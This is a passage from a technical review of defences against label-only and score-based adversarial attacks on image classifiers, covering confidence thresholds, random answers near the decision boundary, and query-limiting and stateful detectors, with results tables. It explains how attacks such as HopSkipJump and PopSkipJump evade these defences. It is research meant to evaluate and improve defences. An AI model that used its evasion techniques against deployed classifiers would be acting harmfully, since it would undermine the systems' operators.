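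This calculation requires the raw scores, which a label-only attacker can't see. The attacker can run C&W on a substitute model, but the target may be less confident in the result than the substitute is. In their 2019 paper on BUZz, Mahmood and colleagues warned that attackers could build high-confidence examples on a substitute to defeat a threshold. The transferred attacks in that paper succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images against a threshold of 0.99, but an attacker who aimed for high confidence might do better.

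A label-only search can find high-confidence adversarial examples without a substitute model. The model names a class only when its confidence is at least τ, so any input it assigns to a wrong class meets the defender's own standard for high confidence. The search can then reduce the distortion while keeping that label.

### Detection at one distance and classification at half of it

In the worked example, a threshold could at most double the distance. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a related result for any classifier that can refuse, which he calls a detector. A detector is robust on an image up to distance ε if it labels the unchanged image correctly and, for each changed version within ε, either refuses or gives the correct label. Refusing the unchanged image counts as an error, so a detector can't score well by refusing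 everything.

Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that always returns a label and is robust on the same images up to ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on the image and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within ε/2 for any image that the detector accepts and returns that image's label. If there is no such image, it returns an arbitrary label.

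Suppose an attacker moves a photograph by at most ε/2 and the detector refuses the result. The search will always find an accepted image, because the detector accepts the original photograph, which is within ε/2. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the changed photograph and so within ε of the original. The detector gives no wrong labels within ε of the original, so the copied label must be right.

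The argument comes from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. It holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including l2 and l-infinity.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust up to ε by refusing any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Laidlaw and Feizi's distance-based method follows this rule when its band is half the attacker's limit. The detector is robust at twice the distance, but its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

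The constructed classifier isn't practical. For every image the detector refuses, it would have to search nearby images for one the detector accepts, which is generally intractable with a neural network. But it uses the detector exactly as trained and needs no additional training data.

### What this means for claimed detection results

Tramèr's theorem gives reviewers a way to check new detectors. Suppose a paper claims that its detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting refusals of attacked images as successes. If so, there exists a classifier, though possibly a slow one, with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at the time.

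Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. Each row below lists a published detector, the accuracy its results imply at its own limit, and the accuracy of the best classifier at half that limit.

| Data and distortion | Detector's limit | Detector | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
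| CIFAR-10, l2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

For many detectors, Tramèr had to estimate accuracy by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. This may subtract the same image twice, so the actual claims could be even stronger.

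One detector's results on handwritten digits implied at least 74% accuracy at an l2 limit of 8.9. That limit is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another, and no detector could flag the change.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not ones designed to avoid detection. Other researchers later broke several of them. The theorem doesn't rule out the remaining claims, because a slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. For example, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but it does far worse on new ones.

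Defences with mathematical guarantees offer some support for his view, since weak attacks can't inflate their claims. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier he considered had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

A detector can pass this check and still be weak. In the barrier-zone tests, a threshold of 0.99 gave 79% clean accuracy, and 89% of the correctly classified images survived transferred attacks. Together these give a robust accuracy of about 70% at a limit of 0.05, which would imply a classifier with 70% at 0.025, or about 6.4/255. That would have been believable, since the best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, but label-only attacks then reduced the detector's robust accuracy to zero.

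### What the theorem leaves open

Refusing could still be useful despite the theorem. Doubling the distance could matter a great deal if it took the attacker past the limit, and a detector may be fast enough to use when the equivalent classifier isn't. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

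More importantly for label-only attacks, Tramèr's definition counts a wrong answer anywhere within the limit, even if finding it would take a trillion queries. A defence could fail this definition and still stop an attacker who can make only a realistic number of queries. To do that, it would have to make wrong answers hard to find, which a plain threshold probably doesn't do, according to the moved-boundary argument.

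### The retest of BUZz

BUZz, which names a class only if several networks agree, relies on keeping the networks' parameters and image transformations secret. *Beware the Black-Box* retested versions with two and eight networks against attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the training data. Three of the four researchers had also helped design BUZz, so the test wasn't independent.

As in the original tests, the attackers trained a substitute model on the defence's answers, then attacked the substitute with six white-box methods. They didn't train the substitute on images the defence had refused. For comparison, another attacker had all the training data with its original labels but couldn't query the defence.

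The table gives the share of attacked images that did not get a wrong class under the most successful of the six untargeted attack methods in each case. Each figure is the undefended network's accuracy plus the published improvement.

| Attacker | CIFAR-10: no defence | 2 networks | 8 networks | Fashion-MNIST: no defence | 2 networks | 8 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of data, with queries | 75.1% | 89.6% | 98.5% | 29.0% | 81.9% | 96.9% |
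| 25%, with queries | 55.1% | 82.5% | 97.0% | 10.8% | 65.0% | 89.1% |
| 50%, with queries | 42.3% | 74.2% | 94.7% | 10.7% | 66.6% | 89.8% |
| 75%, with queries | 39.2% | 73.6% | 94.2% | 9.6% | 69.5% | 91.0% |
| 100%, with queries | 25.9% | 75.2% | 92.6% | 11.1% | 69.6% | 90.6% |
| 100%, no queries | 38.4% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 35.1% | 79.1% | 89.9% |

BUZz resisted these attackers well. When the attacker had all the training data and could query the network, the best attack fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on 74% of images but the eight-network version of BUZz on only 7%. Seven of the nine defences in the study improved on the undefended network by less than 25 percentage points on each dataset. BUZz's clean accuracy fell by about as much as in the original tests.

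Querying the defence sometimes made attacks less effective. On CIFAR-10, the attacker with all the data fooled the eight-network defence on 7.4% of images with queries and 10.8% without them. Queries helped considerably against the undefended network. *Beware the Black-Box* suggests that refusals deprive the attacker of training examples for the substitute, but leaves open whether an attacker could do better by training on the refusals as well. An attacker who finds that queries don't help can ignore the answers, so the higher attack success rate is the safer one to rely on.

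The study also shows that an "unknown" answer guarantees little by itself. It tested another defence that can refuse, *The Odds are Odd*, which checks how a network's raw scores react to random noise. Against the attacker with all the data and queries, this defence raised the share of images that survived the best attack on CIFAR-10 from 25.9% to 57.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the share from 11.1% to 13.5% and reduced clean accuracy by 18 points.

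*Beware the Black-Box* left out HopSkipJump and RayS on the grounds that small amounts of randomness can defeat such attacks. That is a poor reason when testing BUZz, which always gives the same answer to the same image. In the later barrier-zone tests on CIFAR-10, label-only attacks did much better than transferred examples against eight networks with fixed answers. Mahmood and colleagues reached a robust accuracy above 85% only by also randomizing the answers. An attacker using a substitute model has to guess where all the networks will agree on a wrong class, whereas one using a label-only attack can find out by querying the defence.

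On Fashion-MNIST, most images survived the label-only attacks even with fixed answers. For those images, the edge of the wrong-answer region may lie beyond the distortion limit, or the attacks may have failed to find a closer part of it. The survival rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the images would be safe from an attacker with more queries or a better starting point only in the first.

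## Random answers in the low-confidence region

An "unknown" region has a fixed edge that an attacker can search for, because the same image always gets the same answer. A defender can instead always name a class but choose it partly at random when confidence is low. Near the original boundary, the same image can then get "cat" on one query and "dog" on the next, so the attacker can't tell whether a new label came from a change to the image or from chance. But a low-confidence image may also get a wrong label instead of a refusal.

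### Noise in the probabilities

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add random noise to the class probabilities when the model's confidence is not above a threshold θ. Write F(x) for the list of class probabilities. Boundary Defense picks the label from

F(x) if the highest probability is above θ, and F(x) + V otherwise.

V contains a separate random number for each class, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In most of the tests, σ is 0.1.

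Suppose the threshold θ is 0.7 and the model gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40. The noise puts "dog" ahead about 36% of the time. At 0.60 and 0.35 this happens about 4% of the time, and at 0.69 and 0.31 about 0.4%. With two leading classes, the answers are therefore very unreliable near a tie and almost fixed by the time confidence reaches the threshold, so the region has no sharp edge for the attacker to find.

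The noise has a different effect on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Among 1,000 random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest is typically about 0.32. If the model's confidence is 0.29, the leading class still has the highest score after noise is added only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the model usually returns a class that had almost no probability before the noise.

Aithal and Li restrict the noise to low-confidence inputs because changing a label takes heavy noise, which would reduce accuracy too much if added to every input. On ImageNet, adding it everywhere reduced accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. With θ at 0.3, the loss ranged from 0.5 points for a ResNet-50 to 1.5 points for InceptionV3. The handwritten-digit network and a CIFAR-10 network with 97% accuracy lost almost no accuracy at any threshold.

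They also argue mathematically that scrambling low-confidence answers barely reduces accuracy. They assume that the strongest wrong class gets about half of the probability left over by the right class. On this assumption, the right class wins only if its own probability is above about one third, so an answer with lower confidence is almost always wrong already. This underestimates how often such answers are right. In a calibrated classifier, 30% of the answers given with confidence 0.3 are right, and noise will make some of them wrong. The measured loss of accuracy is probably small because few ordinary images have such low confidence.

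### Altering the image instead

*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence that alters the image rather than the probabilities. The model first classifies the original image. If its confidence is at least τ, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it classifies an altered copy of the image and returns the answer for the copy.

Zimmer and colleagues tried three alterations that other researchers had proposed for use on every image. Random noise defence adds normally distributed noise to the pixels. Random cropping cuts out a part of the image and enlarges it to the original size. JPEG compression discards fine detail and gives the same result every time, so this version of the defence isn't random. Zimmer and colleagues included it because the SurFree attack relies on fixed answers, and random answers defeat it too easily to make a useful test.

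The method needs no retraining, but Zimmer and colleagues first calibrated each network by dividing its raw scores by a constant, which changes the confidence but never the label. They expect the best threshold to shift slightly without calibration.

### Which thresholds cover the boundary

Zimmer and colleagues support their method with a proposition that confidence is at most one half during the binary search of a label-only attack. As worded, this can't be right, because the search may start from an image that the model classifies with near certainty. They prove only that the search crosses a tie and that confidence there is at most one half.

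The proof uses the straight line between the original image and an image from a wrong class. It assumes that the two classes share a boundary and that, along the line, the probability of the original class rises in an S-shaped curve and that of the wrong class falls in another. The two classes are equally probable where the curves cross. If the remaining classes have a total probability of ρ at that point, each of the tied classes has (1 − ρ)/2, which is at most one half. This limit applies to any two tied classes, so the S shape isn't essential.

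A threshold above one half therefore covers every tie. It also covers the queries that HopSkipJump uses to estimate the gradient, since they are so close to the tie that the model's confidence is nearly the same as at the tie.

The proposition sets no lower limit on confidence at a tie, so a threshold of 0.3 may miss some ties. If "cat" and "dog" tie at 0.45, Boundary Defense with θ at 0.3 adds no noise, and the attacker gets exact answers on both sides of the boundary. In their proof, Zimmer and colleagues treat the probabilities of the other classes as negligible, which would put the tie close to 0.5, well outside the region where the defense adds noise.

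Aithal and Li nevertheless used a confidence threshold of 0.3 on ImageNet and stopped every targeted label-only attack they tried. Those attacks must have reached images with much lower confidence than the proof assumes. Blending two photographs may spread the probability over many classes, and Zimmer and colleagues note that the first search may end at a boundary with a third class. A single random answer early in the search may misdirect the attack.

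### Boundary Defense against targeted attacks

The next table gives the success rates of targeted label-only attacks in Aithal and Li's main tests. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 100 from ImageNet. The lower and higher thresholds are 0.5 and 0.7 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.1 and 0.3 for ImageNet.

| Data | Attack | No defence | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
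| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 100% | 17% | 9% |
| | Sign-OPT | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 38% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sign-OPT | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 18% | 7% |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Sign-OPT | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 34% | 0% |

These rates are hard to interpret because they have no distortion limit, so a targeted attack's starting photograph already counts as a success. The attack fails only if it ends with an image that no longer gets the target label. This can happen because the noisy model sometimes gives an image the target label by chance, and the attack then moves to that image as if the label were reliable.

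An attacker could guard against this by submitting each new image several times and returning to the last one that consistently got the target label. With no distortion limit, such an attacker would never fail. The table therefore shows how often the noise misleads unmodified attack programs, but not how far from the original an attacker who expects noise would have to stay.

When HopSkipJump did succeed on CIFAR-10, the median distortion was the same with or without the defence, an average change of about 13 steps out of 255 per pixel value. Aithal and Li also plotted the Sign-OPT attack's success against a distortion limit, and success fell as either the threshold or the noise increased.

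The tests of adaptive attacks varied two settings. The first raised the query budget from ten thousand to ten billion, and HopSkipJump's success rate on CIFAR-10 went from 3% to 4% to 0%. At a thousand queries a second, ten billion queries would take almost four months per image, so the attacks presumably stopped long before the limit. The second changed the attacks' step size, which made little difference to the success rates. Neither change deals with random answers. An adaptive attack on this defence would repeat queries, use larger random changes or switch to a search designed for noise.

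The lack of a distortion limit also skews Aithal and Li's comparison with other defences. They report that HopSkipJump succeeded on 100% of images against an adversarially trained MNIST network and on 7% against Boundary Defense. Without a distortion limit, an attack that starts from the target class should succeed on 100% of images against any model with fixed answers. In HopSkipJump's original tests, which used an l-infinity limit of 0.3, the attack's success rate against an adversarially trained digit network was only 11%. The same problem affects Aithal and Li's comparison with six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where the attack's success rate was 100% against every network.

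### Untargeted attacks and SimBA

In untargeted attacks, random labels can help the attacker, because any label except the correct one counts as success. On ImageNet, an attacker may only need to push the model's confidence below the threshold, where the random label will often be wrong. Aithal and Li recognized that success would be trivial without a distortion limit, so they set limits at several times the distortion that the attacks needed against an undefended network.

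The results for score-based attacks varied widely. SimBA changes an image in one random direction after another and keeps each change that lowers the probability of the right class. Without a defence, it succeeded on 100% of ImageNet images, compared with 96% at a threshold of 0.3 and 0% at 0.4. The success rate of Square Attack, which searches with random coloured squares, fell from 100% without a defence to 38% at a threshold of 0.3 and 30% at 0.4.

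SimBA may have scored 96% at a threshold of 0.3 because it crossed the boundary where two classes were tied at a confidence above 0.3, so the defence never acted. But a threshold of 0.4 stopped it completely, and for that to happen, nearly all the images would have to cross between 0.3 and 0.4. Aithal and Li do not explain the sudden drop, and it's hard to know from 100 images and two thresholds whether 0.4 is generally safe.

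Aithal and Li conclude from SimBA that the HopSkipJump paper's suggestion would not work. They call SimBA "surprisingly immune" to large noise in boundary samples and infer that simply removing such samples would not stop it. This is relevant to an unknown class, but SimBA uses the model's probabilities, while the suggestion concerned attacks that use only labels. SimBA can make most of its progress while the model is still confident because it can track falls in the probability of the right class, which a label-only attacker can't observe.

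For untargeted label-only attacks, Aithal and Li plot the success rate against the distortion limit at several thresholds. Success falls steadily as the threshold rises, but untargeted attacks do better than targeted ones at the same setting. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack remain the most successful on small images. These curves are better evidence than the targeted rates because they take distortion into account, although in both cases the attacks make no allowance for noise.

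Aithal and Li did not test transfer attacks. Boundary Defense doesn't change answers with confidence above the threshold, so it can't stop an adversarial image made using a substitute model if the target confidently mislabels it.

### How HopSkipJump copes with noise

HopSkipJump's original tests included region-based classification, a defence that returns the majority label over random points near the submitted image. With 2,000 queries and a less precise binary search, HopSkipJump succeeded on 82% of digits at an l-infinity limit of 0.3 and on 93% at an l2 limit of 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for this type of defence.

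This was a mild test of randomness, because the majority vote removes most of the noise before the attacker sees the label. Boundary Defense, by contrast, adds fresh noise to a single set of probabilities and returns the class that then has the highest value.

Random answers hurt the attack much more when they are not limited to low-confidence inputs. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) replaced 5% of a digit classifier's answers with random other labels, and the median l2 distance that HopSkipJump reached rose from 0.61 to 2.16.

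Binary search is the step of HopSkipJump most vulnerable to random answers. It discards half of the remaining line after every answer, so one wrong answer can make it discard the half that contains the boundary. A search on a 784-pixel digit takes 15 queries, so if each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, more than half of searches include at least one wrong answer. When a search discards the wrong half, HopSkipJump estimates the gradient around a point far from the boundary, where its random changes to the image alter the label only by chance.

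An attacker can counter random answers by repeating every query and taking the majority answer, but this uses as many queries on easy images as on difficult ones. PopSkipJump first estimates how noisy the answers are, then uses that estimate to set the number of queries.

### A binary search that expects wrong answers

PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the search line:

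p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(s(x − z)).

Here x is the position on the line, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The centre of the curve, z, is the boundary the attack is meant to find. The value s determines how steeply the curve rises, and ε is the chance of a wrong answer even far from the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this shape fitted almost every image they examined on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

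The attack starts with a wide range of possible values for z, s and ε. It repeatedly queries the point whose answer should be most informative about these values, then updates the range. A surprising answer makes some values less likely but never rules out half of the line. The search stops when ten more queries would save no more than ten queries in the gradient estimate that follows.

PopSkipJump then calculates how many random changes it needs to estimate the gradient as accurately as HopSkipJump does without noise. If d is the number of pixel values and C is the desired cosine between the estimated and true gradients, the number is approximately

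n = (C² / (1 − C²)) × (d − 1) / α²,

where α measures how strongly the answers depend on which side of the boundary an image is on. At a sharp boundary, α is proportional to 1 − 2ε. Compared with noiseless answers, the attack needs 1.6 times as many changes when 10% of answers are wrong, 25 times as many at 40%, and 2,500 times as many at 49%. At 50% the answers contain no information, and no number of queries is enough.

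### Larger random changes

The size of the random changes matters as much as their number. If the noise makes the answers shift gradually from "dog" to "cat", HopSkipJump's tiny changes barely alter the chance of either label. According to formulas by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, doubling the size of the changes in such a region cuts the number needed to about a quarter.

PopSkipJump changes the image by √d/100 times its distance from the original, where d is the number of input dimensions, while HopSkipJump changes it by 1/d times that distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, PopSkipJump's changes are about 1,700 times larger. Most of each change runs parallel to the boundary, and the perpendicular part is typically 1% of the distance to the original. On networks that always give the same answer for the same image, the larger changes made no significant difference to the results.

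The next table compares the attacks on 500 handwritten digits. Each cell gives the median l2 distance to the boundary, followed by the median number of queries.

| Answers changed at random | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) | 0.60 (14,270) |
| 5% | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) | 0.63 (17,856) |
| 10% | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) | 0.65 (17,931) |

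When 10% of the answers were changed, PopSkipJump needed only 26% more queries, but the Boundary Attack's median distance rose from 0.46 to more than 15. Taking the majority of three answers didn't help the Boundary Attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also attacked networks with several randomized defences, including noise in the pixels, random cropping and randomly disabled neurons. After the same number of iterations, PopSkipJump came about as close to the original image as HopSkipJump did on the undefended network. They conclude that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness" against label-only attacks. But the number of queries grew with the noise and could reach a million per image at high noise levels, so the defences may still stop an attacker with a realistic query limit.

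The distances in the table also make the attack look slightly stronger than it is. After each attack, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the distance from the original image to the point where the line between it and the final image crossed the boundary. They found that point using the network's true probabilities, which an attacker can't see. An image exactly on the boundary is no more likely to get the wrong label than the right one, so an attacker who wants a reliable error has to move the image somewhat farther.

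In these tests, the noise affected every answer. A defence that adds noise only below a confidence threshold may be easier to attack, because answers outside the low-confidence region stay exact. On CIFAR-10, the probability curves were close to a sudden step, which means the low-confidence region can be thin. If a typical random change moves an image all the way across it, most answers will be exact. A wider region would resist attacks better, but widening it requires a higher threshold or a network whose confidence changes more gradually.

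### Noise below a threshold against PopSkipJump

Zimmer and colleagues tested their defence against PopSkipJump, which makes their evidence more relevant than Aithal and Li's. The attacks were untargeted, with 20,000 queries and an l2 limit of 3.0 on CIFAR-10. They measured clean accuracy on all 10,000 test images and robust accuracy on 100 images that the undefended network had classified correctly. They define robust accuracy as the share of those 100 images that survived the attack.

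The table shows the results for random noise defence with a standard deviation of 0.05. The defence is never on at a threshold of 0 and always on at a threshold of 1.

| Threshold τ | Clean accuracy | Survived PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 54% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 71% |
| 1 | 82% | 71% |

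With noise on every image, 71% of images survived the attack, but clean accuracy fell from 95% to 82%. A confidence threshold of 0.8 restored clean accuracy to 94%, but only 59% of images survived, so the attacker regained half of the success lost to the noise.

With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, survival was 49% and 47%, practically the same as without a defence. Thresholds just above one half cover every tie, which suggests that unreliable answers at the boundary were not enough to stop the search. The noise helped only when it also covered images that the model classified with considerable confidence. This fits the idea that PopSkipJump's larger changes reach past a narrow noisy region, although Zimmer and colleagues did not test that explanation.

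The sample is too small to separate neighbouring rows. With 100 images, a survival rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Results vary even within Zimmer and colleagues' paper, which lists survival rates of both 47% and 41% for the undefended CIFAR-10 network against PopSkipJump, one beside the noise results and the other beside the cropping results.

Weaker noise gave a better trade-off in one case. With a standard deviation of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.97, clean accuracy was 94% and 62% of the images survived. Always-on noise at the same level gave the same clean accuracy, but 53% of the images survived. Cropping did little at any threshold that kept clean accuracy high. Between 35% and 49% of the images survived at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8.

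A larger doubt is that the attack may not have been working at full strength, because PopSkipJump failed on almost half of the images even when the network was undefended. The limit of 3.0 allows an average change of about 14 steps out of 255 per pixel value. In the original HopSkipJump tests on CIFAR-10, the median distortion after 20,000 queries was 0.13, so an attack of similar strength should have beaten an undefended network on nearly every image. The networks differed, but both papers tested a DenseNet, so the network probably explains little of the gap. If the attack was weaker than it should have been, all the survival rates in the table are too high.

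The ImageNet test shows this more clearly. With 40,000 queries and an l2 limit of 21, which allows about the same average change per pixel value, 97% of images survived PopSkipJump without any defence, so a defence had little room to improve on that. Stronger settings gave worse results. Noise of 0.05 on every image lowered survival to 91% and clean accuracy from 81% to 76%. Zimmer and colleagues explain that noise changes labels more easily when there are many classes, which helps an untargeted attacker. Boundary Defense's random labels should have the same drawback on ImageNet.

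### JPEG compression against SurFree

SurFree beat the undefended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks more often than PopSkipJump did, so a defence had more room to help. On CIFAR-10, 21% of images survived the attack without a defence. With light JPEG compression on every image, 73% survived and clean accuracy was 92%. Applying the compression only below a confidence threshold of 0.97 raised survival to 83% at the same clean accuracy. On ImageNet, compression below a threshold of 0.3 raised survival from 61% to 82% and reduced clean accuracy by one point.

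The CIFAR-10 survival rate rose and fell as the threshold increased. It was 52% at 0.5, 36% at 0.6, 40% at 0.7, 67% at 0.8 and 44% at 0.9. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it went from 90% at 0.7 to 51% at 0.8 and 94% at 0.9. The choice of 100 images cannot explain swings of about 40 points.

JPEG compression is deterministic, so the defended model still has a fixed boundary. The model's answers with and without compression may disagree where the defence switches between them, which could break that boundary into irregular pieces. SurFree might then do well or badly depending on where it starts. If so, a high survival rate may mean only that SurFree got stuck, and a different search or several starting points could do better. Zimmer and colleagues always picked the best combinations of threshold and compression from these results, which favours combinations that did well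 by chance.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Zimmer and colleagues also compared their method with defences that require training. One of these, OAT, is a form of adversarial training that lets the developer trade accuracy for robustness after training. Another, parametric noise injection, trains the network with random noise in its weights. The table gives survival rates on CIFAR-10 at similar levels of clean accuracy. The thresholded defence uses cropping against PopSkipJump and JPEG compression against SurFree.

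| Defence | Clean accuracy | Survived PopSkipJump | Survived SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| OAT | 91% | 67% | 47% |
| Thresholded defence | 91% | 43% | 84% |
| OAT | 88% | 77% | 82% |
| Thresholded defence | 88% | 46% | 75% |
| Parametric noise injection | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| Thresholded defence | 84% | 43% | 74% |

Adversarial training protected 83% of the images against PopSkipJump at 91% clean accuracy, compared with 43% for the thresholded defence, which was no better than some of the undefended results. Random noise would have been a stronger choice than cropping, since it reached 64% at 87% clean accuracy, but OAT reached 77% at 88%. The thresholded defence beat adversarial training only against SurFree, where its results were erratic.

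The thresholded defence is easier to adopt, since a developer can add it to a finished model in a few lines of code. Adversarial training means training the model again, which takes much more computation. A developer could also use both, but Aithal and Li leave the combination of Boundary Defense with a robust network to future work, and Zimmer and colleagues tested their method only on ordinary networks.

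### Later tests of Boundary Defense

Two papers from 2026 tested Boundary Defense again, but only against score-based attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gave each attack 10,000 queries and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on 100% of images from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With Boundary Defense, it succeeded on 66% of CIFAR-10 images against a ResNet-18 and 88% of ImageNet images against a ResNet-50. The defence lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet.

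The simplest adaptive attack submits each image several times and averages the probabilities. This raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 57% with one answer per image to 66% with five and 70% with ten. The attack ran for at most 1,000 steps, so averaging ten answers took up to 10,000 queries. Averaging should help label-only attackers too, but each label contains less information than a list of probabilities, so they would need more repeats.

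*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates with a budget of 1,000 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 64% of CIFAR-10 images and 84% of ImageNet images against the same two types of network.

Both results are much worse for the defence than Aithal and Li's 30% for Square Attack on ImageNet, but the settings may explain some of the difference. Javeri and colleagues describe the defence as noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the network's raw scores, and Dashtbani and colleagues also describe it as noise on the raw scores. Aithal and Li added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the probabilities, and only when confidence was below the threshold. Adding noise to every answer would be a different defence, without the main idea of Boundary Defense.

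Many newer defences alter the probabilities but not the label, so they lose no accuracy. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the raw scores by a random positive number, so the leading class never changes. They acknowledge that this does nothing against label-only attacks. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, say the same of their method, which distorts the gap between the two highest scores. They add that adaptive attacks on black-box defences "remain largely underexplored".

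## Limiting and detecting queries near the boundary

Refusing to answer and answering at random both change what honest users get. A defender can instead leave the answers unchanged and watch for an attacker's search, which stands out because few honest customers send hundreds of related images. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggested one version, limiting queries near the boundary. Detectors have since stopped nearly all attacks not designed to evade them, but studies disagree about how well they work against attackers who adapt.

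### Limiting all queries

The simplest measure is to limit the number of queries or charge for each one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives Google's price at the time as $1.50 per 1,000 image queries. At that price, the largest budget in the HopSkipJump tests, 25,000 queries, would have cost $37.50. Newer attacks would cost far less. ADBA's median of 115 to 273 queries on ImageNet networks would cost between 17 and 41 cents. A cap or price that stopped such an attack would also drive away ordinary customers.

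### Limiting queries near the boundary

A narrower limit would count only low-confidence queries. The service can do this even if it returns only labels, because it still computes the probabilities. A HopSkipJump attack with 1,000 queries uses about 838 of them to estimate gradients, and all of these are very close to the boundary. If each account could make 50 low-confidence queries a day, the attacker would need 17 accounts or 17 days. Aithal and Li assume for their confidence-triggered noise that a good network classifies most clean images with high confidence. If that is true, an honest user would rarely reach the limit.

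Lee, Fang and Chang describe a method called boundary detection in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026). They trace it to *Decision-based adversarial attack with frequency mixup*, by Xiu-Chuan Li and three co-authors (2022). For each query, the service compares the two highest class probabilities. If they are nearly equal, it counts the query as close to the boundary, and it flags accounts that send many such queries.

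A near-tie between the top two classes is a more precise sign of a boundary search than low confidence. If the model gives "cat" 0.30 and no other class more than 0.05, its confidence is low but the image isn't close to a tie. A model with an unknown class would need a different rule, because the attacker searches where a wrong class reaches the confidence threshold, say 0.9, and the top two probabilities there are far apart. The service would have to count queries whose confidence is close to that threshold.

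Lee and colleagues raise two objections to boundary detection. An attacker can spread the queries over several accounts, and an attacker who has reached the boundary may already be close to success and can finish with another account or a substitute model. The second objection is weaker for HopSkipJump, which reaches the boundary in its first binary search, long before the image resembles the original. Lee and colleagues did not test boundary detection, so its detection and false-alarm rates remain an open question here.

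### Comparing the queries of one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner look for similar queries instead, wherever they lie. Researchers call this stateful detection because the service has to remember past queries. Their detector first turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, using a small neural network called an encoder. They train the encoder on pairs of images to minimize

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²).

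Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it, such as a rotated or brightened one, and e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two different images. The first term pulls e₁ and e₂ together, and the second pushes e₃ and e₄ apart until the distance between them is at least m = √10. Even a slight rotation changes an image's pixels a great deal, so comparing encodings works better than the simpler method of comparing raw pixels.

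The service keeps the encodings of each account's recent queries. When a new query arrives, the service finds the 50 stored encodings closest to its own and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history, and the attacker has to open another account to continue. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore measure the defence by the number of detections per adversarial example, which is the number of accounts the attacker uses up.

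They chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if one customer submitted them all in random order. For 50,000 images, that means about 50 alarms, and the service could close the customer's account after the first. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. False alarms could also be more frequent in practice, because the training images are all different, while a real customer may submit several frames of one video.

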